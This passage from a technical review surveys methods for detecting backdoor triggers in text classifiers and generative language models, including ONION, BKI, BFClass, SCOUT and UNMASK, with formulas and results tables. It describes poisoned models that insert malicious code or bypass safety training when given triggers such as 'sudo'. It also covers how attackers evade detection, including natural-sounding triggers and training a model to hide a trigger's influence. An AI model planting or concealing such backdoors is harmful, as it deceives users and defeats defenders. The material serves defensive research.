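The score also depends on the rest of the text. Suppose a text of n words has perplexity p, and someone inserts a word with probability q. Ignoring its effect on the other words, the new perplexity is

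(pⁿ / q)^(1/(n+1))

If p is 100 and q is one in 100 million, inserting the word into a 10-word text raises perplexity to about 351, so its score is 251. In a 100-word text, perplexity rises only to about 115, and the same word scores 15. The score is also lower when the surrounding text is more natural. In a 10-word text with a perplexity of 30, it would be about 88. A threshold that works for short, informal reviews may therefore miss every trigger in long ones.

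Mistakes do more harm when the defender discards whole texts instead of deleting single words. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used ONION to filter training data for translation and question answering. With the threshold at zero, ONION flagged every example containing a rare trigger such as "GF", along with between 59% and 85% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset. Discarding the flagged examples stopped the attack completely, but on one translation dataset the resulting model's quality score fell from 52.4 to 47.3.

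ONION flags a text if even one word scores above the threshold. If 2% of ordinary words score that high, independently of one another, a 20-word text has a 33% chance of a false alarm, and a 50-word text has a 64% chance.

### Finding the trigger but missing the attack

Wang and colleagues used ONION as a baseline for their own defense. They ran it on inputs to masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many masked positions at once. Each test used 100 triggered inputs and the same inputs with the trigger removed. ONION's score for an input was the highest score of any word in it.

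| Attack | Trigger ranked first | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting malicious code | 84% | 29% |
| Bypassing safety training | 91% | 51% |
| Changing an attribute of the answer | 80% | 19% |
| Inserting chosen content | 33% | 12% |
| Eight attacks with rare triggers, averaged for each of four models | 89–91% | 56–59% |

The gap already seen for coding requests appears in every row, because detection compares words across texts, where length and surrounding language vary. Ranking compares words within one text, so neither difference can put the trigger at a disadvantage.

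With 100 clean inputs and a 5% false-positive rate, the detection threshold lies at about the fifth-highest clean score. A few requests containing a surname or a technical term can therefore push the threshold above the scores of most triggers. The film reviews show the same effect on a small scale. "Mb" easily ranks first in its own sentence, where the only other word deleted scored 4.05, but it still scores below "soccer" in a clean sentence.

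The first four attacks all used the trigger "sudo" at the start of the request. This may have made detection harder, because GPT-2 has no earlier words from which to predict the first one. A trigger there raises perplexity mainly by making the following words less predictable. For each of these attacks, Wang and colleagues used two poisoned models that the attack's inventors had released. ONION's results were identical for both, as one would expect, because the method does not use the suspect model.

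Scoring individual words helped. A simpler filter that used only the perplexity of the whole text detected 10% to 35% of triggered inputs and did worse than ONION in every test. But a word's effect on the model's output is also useful evidence. UNMASK, the defense that Wang and colleagues propose, measures both fit and effect, and it detected at least 95% of triggered inputs in every test in the table.

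ONION's ranking is still useful to an investigator who already suspects a particular text, because the trigger is likely to be at or near the top. An insertion test on the suspect model can then show whether the word changes the output. Used as an automatic alarm, ONION would miss between two-fifths and nearly nine-tenths of the attacks in the table.

### Scoring with a masked language model

GPT-2 judges a word only from what comes before it. A masked language model such as BERT can use the words on both sides. Roh, Cheng and Fang (2022), in *MSDT*, built a variant of ONION on this idea. They score a text by masking each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities that BERT gives to the hidden words:

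PLL(W) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other words in W)

MSDT deletes each word in turn and computes this score for the remaining text. It then averages the scores and removes any word whose deletion gives a score far from the average. MSDT uses BERT as a language model and does not measure how the poisoned classifier uses each word, although the classifier attacked in the tests was also based on BERT.

Roh and colleagues compared the two methods on attacks that inserted rare strings. The third dataset, DBpedia, had ten classes in their experiment.

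| Dataset | Fall in attack success, ONION | Fall in attack success, MSDT | Loss of clean accuracy, ONION | Loss of clean accuracy, MSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 84.4 | 79.5 | 1.93 | 0.04 |
| AG News | 47.7 | 78.0 | 0.44 | 11.33 |
| DBpedia | 42.3 | 84.0 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

All figures are in percentage points. MSDT stopped many more attacks on AG News and DBpedia, but it lowered clean accuracy on AG News by more than 11 points. This loss may be partly due to how MSDT chooses which words to delete. It measures distance from the average in both directions, so it can also delete a word whose removal makes the text read much worse, and such a word may be important to the meaning.

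The AG News comparison is not quite fair to ONION either. Roh and colleagues state that they set ONION's threshold to zero, but their AG News figures for ONION match those Qi and colleagues published for a tuned threshold. A threshold of zero helped ONION considerably on SST-2, so it might have narrowed the gap on AG News too.

MSDT can be more selective than ONION. In a review containing the phrase "shoddy airport mb security", ONION deleted "airport", "mb" and "security", while MSDT deleted only the trigger, "mb". Both methods still depend on the trigger not fitting the sentence.

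### When the trigger is an ordinary word

ONION did well against common-word triggers in the 2021 experiments, but those attacks inserted the words at random. A trigger that fits its position, such as "please" at the start of a request, is likely to score near zero or below, like the harmless words around it, so ONION could miss it.

A lower threshold does not solve this. *TrapVLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and written instructions, tested ONION on triggers designed to read naturally. With a threshold of zero, ONION detected 4 of 148 triggered instructions. Lowering the threshold to −5 raised the detection rate to 57%, but ONION then also altered 95% of the clean instructions. It did not remove a whole trigger at any threshold tested. When a trigger fits the sentence as well as the words around it do, a defender cannot use perplexity to tell them apart.

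Triggers can be hidden in program code in a similar way. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) gives the example of an attacker who renames a function "ParseFunction". Deleting the name leaves the function unnamed, so perplexity rises and ONION gives the trigger a low score. A method that measured each word's influence on the model's decision gave the trigger a high score.

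### Use on program code

Some attacks on code models insert a statement that never runs, so the program behaves as before. One example raises an error if a random number is below zero, which never happens. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested ONION on such triggers after replacing GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model of the same design trained on source code.

For each program, they took as many of the highest-scoring tokens as the trigger contained. When the task was summarizing code, 42% of these tokens belonged to the trigger if the attacker always inserted the same statement, and 21% if the statement varied. Even so, deleting only the highest-scoring token almost always prevented the attacker's output when the statement was fixed. When it varied, deleting one token worked in only 3% of cases, but deleting five worked in more than 95%. Much as with a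 fixed trigger sentence, removing a few tokens can disable the backdoor even if most of the trigger remains.

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which every token of an inserted trigger statement scored below zero, while ordinary tokens such as "static" scored above zero. With a threshold of zero, ONION would delete those ordinary tokens and keep the whole trigger. This is probably because removing one token from a statement leaves broken code, which is less natural than the complete statement.

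Their solution, KillBadCode, still scores tokens by perplexity but adds up each token's scores over the entire training set. An ordinary token may score high in one program and low in another, but a trigger that fits badly wherever the attacker inserted it ends up with a high total. KillBadCode then discards the training examples that contain the tokens with the highest totals. In 20 tests covering several attacks and tasks, it caught all the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged an average of 8.3% of the clean ones. Because it needs many examples with the same trigger, it can clean a training set but cannot check a single new input.

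## Finding trigger words across a poisoned training set

KillBadCode works because the same trigger appears in many programs in the training set, and the same idea applies to ordinary text. A defender who has the training set can score the words in every example and look for one that repeatedly scores high in examples with the same label.

In a single review, "dull" can affect the prediction nearly as much as "cf" does, but its effect varies across thousands of reviews. It matters a lot in a short review with no other opinion words and very little in a long, hostile one, and some positive reviews contain it too ("never dull"). In the poisoned reviews, "cf" nearly always decides the prediction, and the label is always the target. Attackers usually take the texts they poison from other classes, so the rest of each text points away from the target label, which leave-one-out requires.

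Averaging also reduces the noise from sentences damaged by erasure. If a word's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 from text to text, its average over 500 texts has a standard error of about 0.02.

Counting labels can be enough to find a rare trigger. If "cf" occurs only in poisoned texts, every text containing it has the attacker's target label, and *BFClass* reports that rare triggers stand out in such counts. More common words are harder to catch. Suppose a word occurs in 5% of the texts, split evenly between two labels, and an attacker inserts it into another 1% that all carry the target label. Only about 58% of the texts containing the word then have the target label, which is unremarkable, so the defender also needs evidence of how the word affects the model's predictions.

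Once the defender has found the trigger, they can discard the poisoned examples and train a new model on the rest. This removes the backdoor but does not help someone who downloads a poisoned model without its training data.

### Backdoor Keyword Identification

Chen and Dai (2020) introduced an early method of this kind, BKI, in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*. The defender has the poisoned model and its training set, but has no trusted clean data and does not know the trigger or the target label.

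An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates its hidden state after each word. BKI gives each word two scores. One is the size of the update when the model reads the word. The other is an erasure score: BKI deletes the word, runs the model again, and measures how far the last hidden state has moved. With hᵢ for the state after word i, h for the last state of the intact text, and h′ for the last state after the deletion,

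f(wᵢ) = max |hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁| + max |h − h′|

where "max" picks the largest change in any single number of the hidden state. The score has no sign and doesn't refer to the label, so it shows that a word changes the model's state without showing which label the word favors. It is also expensive to compute. The 25,000 film reviews in one of the test sets average 231 words, so BKI needs almost six million runs.

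BKI keeps the five highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords. Keeping only one would be risky when the trigger is a sentence, because the top word can differ between texts. With the trigger "time flies like an arrow", Chen and Dai found that "flies" scored highest in some poisoned texts and "arrow" in others, while the trigger's other words scored no higher than ordinary ones. A list of five usually includes both "flies" and "arrow".

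The next step combines the keywords of all texts in a dictionary. Each entry is a pair of a word and a label, with the number of texts that produced the pair (num) and the word's mean score in those texts. Separating the labels keeps innocent uses of a trigger word in other classes from diluting its score. BKI then ranks the entries by

g = mean score × log₁₀(num) × log₁₀(s / num), with s = (αn)²

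where n is the number of training texts and α is a setting, which Chen and Dai fixed at 0.1. With 25,000 texts, αn is 2,500 and s is 6.25 million. Three entries with invented counts show how the formula works:

| Entry | Texts (num) | Mean score | log₁₀(num) | log₁₀(s / num) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 500 | 1.5 | 2.70 | 4.10 | 16.6 |
| Outlier | 2 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 6.49 | 5.9 |
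| Common word | 2,500 | 0.5 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 5.8 |

The outlier has twice the trigger's mean score but ranks far below it because only two texts produced it. The common word ranks low because its mean score is low.

The product of the two logarithms is largest when num equals αn, but the peak is very flat. The product is 11.5 at 2,500 texts and 10.5 at both 250 and 25,000. The formula therefore filters out very rare words and ranks the rest mostly by mean score. The last factor, which Chen and Dai describe as a penalty on very frequent words, mainly stops high counts from raising a word's rank.

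BKI takes the top-ranked word as the trigger and discards every text whose five keywords include it. A text that contains the word but doesn't have it as a keyword stays in the training set. The defender then trains a new model on the remaining texts.

### Two tests with different results

Chen and Dai trained 24 poisoned LSTMs, one for each of six trigger sentences in each of four datasets. The number of poisoned texts was 2% to 4% of the number of clean ones, and the attacks succeeded at least 92% of the time. In all 24 cases, the top-ranked word belonged to the trigger sentence. BKI discarded more than 91% of the poisoned texts (recall), and more than 90% of the texts it discarded were poisoned (precision).

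After retraining, attack success was between 10% and 15% on the film reviews and below 12% on the other datasets. Ordinary mistakes would produce about the same rate on the film reviews, since the classifier gets about 13% of clean reviews wrong.

Precision was lowest, at 90.4%, when the top-ranked word was "late", from the trigger "it's never too late to mend". "Late" is common enough to be a keyword in some clean reviews, and BKI discarded about 50 of those reviews. Scoring pairs of neighboring words raised precision to 98.6% for that trigger, because "late to" is rarer. Across all 24 models, though, the lowest recall with pairs was 83%.

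BKI always returns a top-ranked word, even when the data is clean. On the four clean datasets, it discarded 0.9% to 6.9% of the texts, and accuracy after retraining fell by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The top-ranked word is therefore not evidence of an attack by itself, and the defender still needs an insertion test.

Qi and colleagues got much weaker results when they compared BKI with ONION on SST-2, using a BiLSTM and a BERT classifier. The table gives the average fall in attack success over the two models, in percentage points:

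| Trigger | BKI | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 20 | 53 |
| Words of middling frequency | 13 | 68 |
| Common words | 18 | 34 |
| A fixed sentence | 13 | 23 |
| All attacks | 16 | 44 |

BKI cost slightly less clean accuracy, 0.9 points compared with 1.4.

The type of model does not explain the difference between the two tests. The average fall was even smaller on the BiLSTM (13 points) than on BERT (19 points), although BKI might seem better suited to the BiLSTM, which has a word-by-word hidden state that BERT lacks.

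The number of triggers better explains the results for the word attacks. BKI assumes a single backdoor and discards texts based on one word. Each of Qi and colleagues' word attacks used several trigger words, with one per text on SST-2. A later study that reused their triggers lists five for each attack. If the five are equally common, discarding the texts that contain one of them leaves the other four working, so attack success should fall by about a fifth. For rare words, it fell by 19 and 21 points. A defender could repeat the procedure to find the other triggers, but would need a separate rule for when to stop because BKI always returns a word.

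This does not explain the weak result on sentence triggers, which Chen and Dai designed the method for. Text length may be part of the reason. Their datasets average 46 to 272 words per text, while SST-2 averages 19. Five keywords are more than a quarter of a 19-word text, so the dictionary fills up with ordinary words, each with more influence than it would have in a long review.

A filter can also catch most of the poisoned texts and still not stop the attack. If an attacker poisons 10% of the texts and the filter removes 80% of those, about 2% of the remaining texts are poisoned. In Chen and Dai's film-review experiments, poisoning 2% of the texts was enough for an attack success rate of at least 98%.

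### BFClass

*BFClass* starts from the way a word fits its sentence and uses the suspect model only at the end. It relies on ELECTRA, a language model whose developers trained it to recognize words that another model had swapped into a text. An inserted trigger resembles a swapped word, so ELECTRA tends to pick it out. The method has three stages:

1. ELECTRA scores every token in each training text, and the highest-scoring one becomes that text's nominee.
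2. For each nominated word, BFClass counts the nominations under each label and takes the largest count, which it calls the label association. It keeps the word only if this count is high enough for a working backdoor.
3. BFClass discards the texts whose nominee is one of the remaining words. If a text contains such a word but has a different nominee, BFClass runs the poisoned model with and without the word and discards the text if the prediction changes. This stage is called remove-and-compare.

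The minimum count in the second stage comes from experiments on how much poison an attack needs. For BERT, the share of training texts that an attacker must poison to reach 90% success is at least roughly

0.15% + 0.092 × (share of texts that contain the word)

A common word needs more poisoned examples to work as a trigger, because the model also sees it in many clean texts with other labels. In a set of 42,500 film reviews, the trigger "director" had a label association of 393, above its minimum of 282, so BFClass kept it. "Beginnings" had only 4, below its minimum of 65. "The" had 713, more than any trigger, but the minimum for a word that common was 3,679.

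In tests with five medium-frequency triggers per dataset, BFClass found every trigger on three datasets with no false alarms. Both of the first two stages were necessary. Without ELECTRA's candidate words, fewer than 2% of the words BFClass flagged were triggers, and without the minimum count, fewer than 5% were.

BFClass discarded 95% to 97% of the poisoned texts. After retraining, attack success was 11% to 16%, close to the 9% to 17% for models trained only on the clean texts.

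Remove-and-compare is leave-one-out applied to a few words instead of all of them. It caught many poisoned texts in which ELECTRA had flagged a word other than the trigger. Without it, the share of poisoned texts discarded fell from 95% to 72% on a dataset of restaurant and business reviews, but attack success rose only from 13% to 17%. About 22 poisoned texts per trigger remained, roughly the minimum that BFClass estimates a working attack needs on that dataset, so the backdoor largely failed to form.

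These results apply to one-word triggers. When Jin and colleagues retested BFClass, they found that, like the filter based on flip rates, it stopped word triggers but not triggers made of whole sentences or grammatical patterns.

### AttDef

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which reused the triggers of Qi and colleagues, also introduced AttDef, the method mentioned earlier that needs less computation than leave-one-out. AttDef ranks tokens by relevance propagation, which starts with the model's score for the predicted label and works backward through the layers. At each layer, it divides the score among the units that contributed to it, until every input token has a share.

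When the defender has the training set, AttDef uses it to build a list of suspect words. A word goes on the list if it receives a high share in enough texts with the same label (at least 0.5% of the training set). The defender does not discard any examples or retrain the model. When a new input arrives, ELECTRA first checks whether any token looks out of place. If one does, AttDef masks every listed word and every other token with a high share in that input, and the poisoned model classifies what is left.

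Li and colleagues compared AttDef with BFClass on four datasets, using three word attacks and one sentence attack on each. Precision is the share of listed words that were triggers, and recall is the share of triggers that were listed.

| Average over all attacks | AttDef | BFClass |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Fall in attack success (points) | 80.0 | 23.4 |
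| Loss of clean accuracy (points) | 2.9 | −0.1 |

AttDef had lower precision, since about five out of six words on its list were not triggers, but it stopped far more attacks. Its higher recall cannot explain the whole difference, because its recall was 18 percentage points higher while the share of attacks it stopped was 57 points higher.

Much of the difference comes from how each method uses the list. Masking a non-trigger word usually does little harm because the other words still support the right label, so AttDef can tolerate a long and inaccurate list. It also searches for the trigger again in each new input. On long film reviews with medium-frequency triggers, its list contained essentially none of the real triggers, yet attack success fell by 91 points, compared with 52 points when inputs were scored without the list. Masking non-trigger words that favor the target label may have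 contributed to the larger fall, since using the list also increased the loss of clean accuracy from 2.0 to 5.8 points.

BFClass showed the opposite pattern in that test, finding 73% of the triggers but lowering attack success by only 0.04 points. Li and colleagues explain that BFClass discards a text only if removing the suspected trigger changes the prediction. Their attack put five trigger words into each long review, so removing one would not change the prediction.

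This explanation doesn't quite match the original method, which discards a text without that check when ELECTRA has nominated the trigger. If Li and colleagues applied the check to every text, their comparison understates what BFClass can do. BFClass would still have difficulty with texts containing several triggers, because ELECTRA nominates only one word per text.

### Newer filters

BKI, BFClass and AttDef date from 2020 to 2023 and were tested on classifiers that are small by current standards. Some later filters do not score words. CUBE, which *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) lists beside BKI, groups the training texts by their representations inside the model and discards the outliers.

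Word removal is still in use, however. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that resembles BKI but measures each word's effect on the target label. The filter first trains a small temporary classifier on a class-balanced part of the poisoned data. It then runs leave-one-out on every text with the target label and scores each word by how much that label's logit falls. It averages each word's scores across these texts, flags words whose averages are above a chosen percentile, and discards every target-label text that contains a flagged word. The defender then trains the final model on the remaining texts. The process adds 19% to 32% to training time.

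Afane and colleagues were especially interested in triggers that suit their context. In one attack, mentioning "TikTalk", a fictional social media platform, made a mental health classifier label people with a social media addiction as psychologically healthy. In another, "fever" pushed a diagnosis toward hypertension. The third made medical chatbots recommend a particular provider whenever a patient used words related to vision. The table gives the average attack success rate for each kind of trigger, over all the models and datasets tested:

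| Trigger | No defense | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 97% | 15% | 12% |
| A fixed sentence | 97% | 22% | 12% |
| A grammatical pattern | 77% | 52% | 33% |
| Biblical style | 97% | 58% | 49% |
| "TikTalk" | 98% | 71% | 33% |
| "Fever" | 86% | 64% | 28% |
| Words related to vision | 76% | 62% | 30% |

SCOUT and ONION did about equally well against rare words. SCOUT's advantage was much larger for the last three triggers, which fit their sentences, but about three in ten of those attacks still succeeded against it. The comparison also included STRIP and two other defenses, but not BKI, so it doesn't show how much SCOUT improves on that older method.

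To use SCOUT, a defender must either know the target label in advance or repeat the analysis for each label, and the diagnosis dataset has 22. Like BKI, SCOUT flags words as suspicious even in clean data. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, it would always flag about 50 of 5,000 scored words. In film reviews, these would probably include words like "excellent", which consistently favor the positive label because they express praise. Discarding the texts that contain flagged words seems to do little harm, since clean accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points in the 24 tests with standard attacks.

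Filters for models that write text can examine the responses in the training data instead of the input words. Chen and colleagues propose such a filter in the 2025 study in which ONION flagged most of the clean translation examples. A small reference model translates each input, and an example is suspicious if part of its response has little in common with that translation. The filter then groups the suspicious responses by the words they contain. Poisoned responses cluster together because they repeat the same malicious phrase, while clean ones are more varied. On two full translation datasets, this caught at least 96% of the poisoned examples and flagged almost no clean ones. Because the method doesn't need to find the trigger, it worked about equally well when the trigger was a rare word, a combination of words or a grammatical pattern, but it also doesn't tell the defender what the trigger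 is.

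## Locating triggers in models that generate text

With a classifier, an investigator can score an erasure by how much it changes the probability of the predicted label. A generative model's answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and for each one the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To score an erasure, the investigator has to reduce the change in all these probabilities, or in the finished text, to a single value.

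Triggers are also harder to tell apart from ordinary words than they are in classification. Almost every content word in a request should affect the answer, whereas a review may contain only one or two words like "dull" that could decide its label. Suppose "sudo" is a trigger that makes a model add malicious code, and a request reads "sudo write a Python function that sorts a list". Erasing "sudo" changes the answer, but so does erasing "Python" or "sorts".

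### Measuring a change in free text

One option is to compare the model's predictions before and after erasing a word. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) does this with whole sentences from a set of documents. For each sentence, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two predictions at every token of the answer and adds up the results.

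Another is to keep the original answer and measure how much less likely it becomes. *ContextCite* (2024) defines this as a fall in log-probability. For an answer R to a prompt x,

fall = log P(R | x) − log P(R | x with parts erased)

The model doesn't write anything new for this. It runs once on the shortened prompt with the old answer attached.

The defender can also have the model answer again and compare the two answers. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) does this with BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of words to measure how similar two texts are. The comparison works even when the defender sees only the text of the answers.

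| Measure | What the defender needs | Work per erasure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between predictions | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | One run | Harmless changes of wording also count |
| Likelihood of the original answer | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | One run, once the answer exists | A few decisive tokens can get lost in a long answer |
| Similarity of two answers | The text alone | One complete new answer | Answers to the same prompt also vary by chance |

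Writing a new answer for every erasure is slow. In timings by Wang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model took 5.9 seconds per answer on coding requests averaging 67 tokens. Leave-one-out would need 68 answers per request, which would take almost seven minutes, or about two minutes if the model wrote eight answers at a time.

Similarity also performed poorly in a test by Chen and colleagues. The method they tested uses a translation model to translate each training input into another language and back, then flags the example if the poisoned model's answer changes a lot. It flagged 29% to 40% of the examples with word triggers and 45% to 54% of the clean ones, so picking examples at random would have worked better. Part of the reason may be that the trigger often survived translation, in which case the attacker's phrase would appear in both answers and make them look more alike. Erasing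 the trigger would avoid that problem, but the answers would still vary by chance.

How the defender combines the changes across an answer can matter as much as the measure. Suppose the trigger decides only the first token of a 50-token answer. Erasing the trigger lowers that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001 but leaves the rest unchanged, because the model continues malicious text once it has begun. The log-probability of the answer falls by 6.8. Erasing the harmless word "Python" lowers the probability of all 50 tokens from 0.9 to 0.7, so the log-probability falls by 12.6 and "Python" scores higher than the trigger. If the defender instead averages only the five largest falls, the trigger scores 1.36 and "Python" scores 0.25.

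### How UNMASK scores a token

UNMASK, the defense by Wang and colleagues (not the study of the same name by Ravuru and Srivastava), averages the five largest changes in this way. It works on masked diffusion language models. Such a model starts from an answer made entirely of mask tokens. At each step it predicts all the hidden tokens at once and fills in some of them, until none are left. Because the model was trained on text with tokens hidden throughout, it can also fill a gap in the prompt using the words on both sides.

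UNMASK gives each prompt token an influence score, which is an erasure score. It replaces the token with a mask and compares the model's predictions for a fully masked answer before and after. If pⱼ is the original prediction at answer position j and qⱼ is the prediction with prompt token i masked, the change at that position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

d(i, j) = Σ over the vocabulary pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

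The influence of token i is the average of the five largest values of d(i, j) across 128 answer positions.

These predictions come from the first step, before the model has filled in any of the answer. To check whether the first step was a good choice, Wang and colleagues measured the trigger's influence across all 128 steps in three poisoned models. It peaked within the first eight steps in 86% to 99% of prompts. By step 16 it had fallen to between 2% and 7% of its starting value, because the malicious text was already in place and no longer depended on the trigger.

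The second score, independence, measures how poorly the rest of the prompt explains a token. It uses two probabilities from the suspect model:

- c is the probability of the token when only that token is masked, so the model can use the rest of the prompt.
- m is the probability of the token when the whole prompt is masked.

independence = m / (m + c)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The token has probability m if somebody inserted it without regard to the context, and probability c if it belongs there. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that somebody inserted the token is m / (m + c).

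Dividing by m + c corrects for rarity, which caused many of ONION's false alarms. A surname is improbable in any text, so both c and m are small. Its independence is above one half only if the surrounding words make it less likely than it would be with no context.

The final suspicion score is influence multiplied by independence. In this example, with invented numbers, only the trigger scores high on both:

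| Token | Influence | c | m | Independence | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo | 4.5 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.990 | 4.46 |
| Python | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| um | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.909 | 0.02 |

"Python" affects the answer more than "sudo" does, but it fits the request. A stray "um" is out of place but barely affects the answer.

UNMASK scores each input by its highest token score. The defender sets the threshold using clean prompts, as with leave-one-out. If an input's score exceeds the threshold, UNMASK flags the input and reports its highest-scoring token as the suspected trigger.

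### Detection, localization and time

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on the same attacks as ONION, using 40 poisoned models. Eight respond to "sudo", and the other 32 respond to rare tokens, such as "kerfuffle", at any position. Wang and colleagues trained those 32 themselves, using an attack that several of them had helped develop.

At a 5% false-positive rate, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered inputs on average. The best of seven methods adapted from other kinds of models detected 54.8%. STRIP detected at most 7% of triggered inputs in the "sudo" models, barely above its false-positive rate. It relies on a classifier's label staying the same when other words change, so this result fits the observation that changing almost any word in a request changes the answer.

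UNMASK identified the right token in 94% to 100% of triggered inputs, compared with 33% to 91% for ONION. Its threshold also worked fairly well on models without a backdoor, where it wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of prompts.

A check took between 0.09 and 0.95 seconds on one high-end processor. For a prompt of n tokens, the model processes n + 2 inputs in one batch: the original, one masked version per token, and the fully masked prompt. It makes a single prediction for each. Writing an answer took 5 to 63 times as long as the check when the model wrote one answer at a time, and 2 to 12 times as long per answer when it wrote eight together. A defender can therefore withhold a suspicious request before the model starts to answer it.

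Once they knew the trigger, Wang and colleagues could also remove the backdoor. They trained each model to make the same first-step predictions with the trigger as it had made without it. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, and the average quality rating of ordinary answers hardly changed.

### Erasure without the independence score

To see how much each score contributes, Wang and colleagues also ran the detector with influence alone and with independence alone. They report AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC and then the detection rate at 5% false positives. The first four rows are for LLaDA-8B, and the last row gives the range over four models.

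| Attack | Influence alone | Independence alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting malicious code | 0.995; 96% | 0.999; 100% | 1.000; 100% |
| Bypassing safety training | 0.725; 2% | 1.000; 100% | 1.000; 100% |
| Changing an attribute of the answer | 0.924; 67% | 0.971; 84% | 0.994; 99% |
| Inserting chosen content | 0.503; 5% | 1.000; 100% | 0.985; 100% |
| Eight attacks with rare triggers | 0.855–0.901; 35–46% | 0.952–0.995; 66–99% | 0.992–1.000; 99–100% |

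Using influence alone means relying only on erasure, as leave-one-out does on a classifier. This locates the trigger almost perfectly when the trigger makes the model insert malicious code, but does no better than guessing when it makes the model insert chosen content, even though the content attack succeeded on 96% of triggered inputs. A trigger can therefore control the answer without standing out in an erasure test.

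The trigger's median suspicion score helps to explain this. It was 4.56 for malicious code and 0.08 for chosen content. In the content attack, masking the trigger probably changes the first-step predictions only slightly, perhaps because most of the answer stays normal. Many ordinary words would then have more influence than the trigger. Each clean prompt in the test was a triggered prompt with the trigger deleted, so if an ordinary word has the highest score in both versions, the two prompts will have about the same score and AUROC will be close to 0.5.

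In the safety attack, triggered inputs tended to score higher than clean ones (AUROC 0.725), but only 2% of them exceeded the threshold. Some clean prompts must have had very influential words. This could plausibly happen when a single word makes a request harmful, because masking that word could turn a refusal into an ordinary answer.

These figures are for flagging. The ablation results do not include how often influence alone would rank the trigger first within its own prompt, but the near-chance AUROC for the content attack suggests that it often would not for that attack.

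Independence was the stronger of the two scores in every row. Erasure still helped, particularly for rare triggers on LLaDA-8B, where detection rose from 66% of inputs with independence alone to 99% with the product of the two scores. It probably helped mainly by lowering the scores of odd but harmless words. For the content attack, adding erasure slightly lowered AUROC.

The independence score measures more than fluency, which is what ONION tests. When Wang and colleagues took c and m from the clean model that the attacker had started from, detection of the rare triggers fell from 99% to 46%, so some of the evidence must come from how poisoning changed the model. The attack mixes the trigger in among the mask tokens during training. This may make the poisoned model assign a higher probability to the trigger when the whole prompt is masked, which would raise m.

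### Limits of the UNMASK tests

Every trigger in the tests was text inserted into an existing prompt. The main results cover single-token triggers, although UNMASK also detected most triggers of two or three tokens. Wang and colleagues did not test triggers that consist of a request's grammar or style.

The clean prompts are the triggered prompts with the trigger deleted, so the two sets have the same topics and phrasing. The clean prompts were also tidy instructions from the same source as those used to set the threshold, whereas real users paste in error messages, mix languages and make typos. A typo such as "Pyhton" could, like a trigger, be both influential and hard to predict from its context, so the false-positive rate could be higher in ordinary use.

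The tests with common words are encouraging but cover only one kind of attack. Wang and colleagues trained backdoors that respond to "please", "given" or "function" at the start of a coding request, and UNMASK detected all the triggered inputs with a 5% false positive rate. All three triggers inserted malicious code, where influence alone is nearly enough for detection. A backdoor that used "please" to insert content chosen by the attacker might go undetected, because the word would fit its context and have little measurable influence.

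An attacker who knows the method could also train the model to hide the trigger's influence. When Wang and colleagues tried this by penalizing changes to the first-step predictions, the success rate of the malicious-code attack fell from 82% to 6%. The same penalty might weaken the content attack much less, because that attack already works with a weak signal at the first step.

### Autoregressive models

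Most chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. They usually have no mask token and cannot use later words to fill a gap, so UNMASK's independence score does not transfer directly. A separate language model could supply a similar score, but the test with clean models suggests it would work less well against some attacks.

Researchers have found several ways to erase tokens without a mask token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares methods that replace a sentence with end-of-text tokens to one that substitutes plausible words chosen by a masked language model. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the token in place but prevents every position from attending to it, so the model cannot use the token and the other tokens keep their positions.

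Most of this work aims to explain answers, not to find backdoors. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token by how much it raises the probability of the model's answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the passages in a long context that led to an answer. This is useful after an attacker has planted false information in documents that a model consults. In one such test, the method identified 89% of the planted passages.

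TracLLM reduces the number of erasures by searching in groups. To find five passages among 200, it divides them into ten groups, scores each group as a unit, and keeps the five with the highest scores. It splits each of those in half and repeats until each group holds one passage. This takes at most about 60 group scores instead of 200 individual ones. A defender could search a long prompt for a trigger in the same way, provided that the group containing the trigger scores high enough to be kept in every round.

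Wang, Zou and colleagues also explain when leave-one-out fails on passages. If a context contains both a planted instruction to give a certain date and a genuine article with the same date, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get low scores even though either alone is enough to produce the answer. The models in these experiments had no backdoor, however. A planted passage affects the answer through its meaning, as any relevant passage would, so a method that finds planted passages may not find a meaningless trigger.

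The most direct evidence on backdoored autoregressive models comes from *Patcher*, which uses gradients in place of erasure. The defender starts with one reported prompt and the unsafe answer it produced. With eᵢ for the numerical representation of prompt token i, the token's score is the length of the gradient

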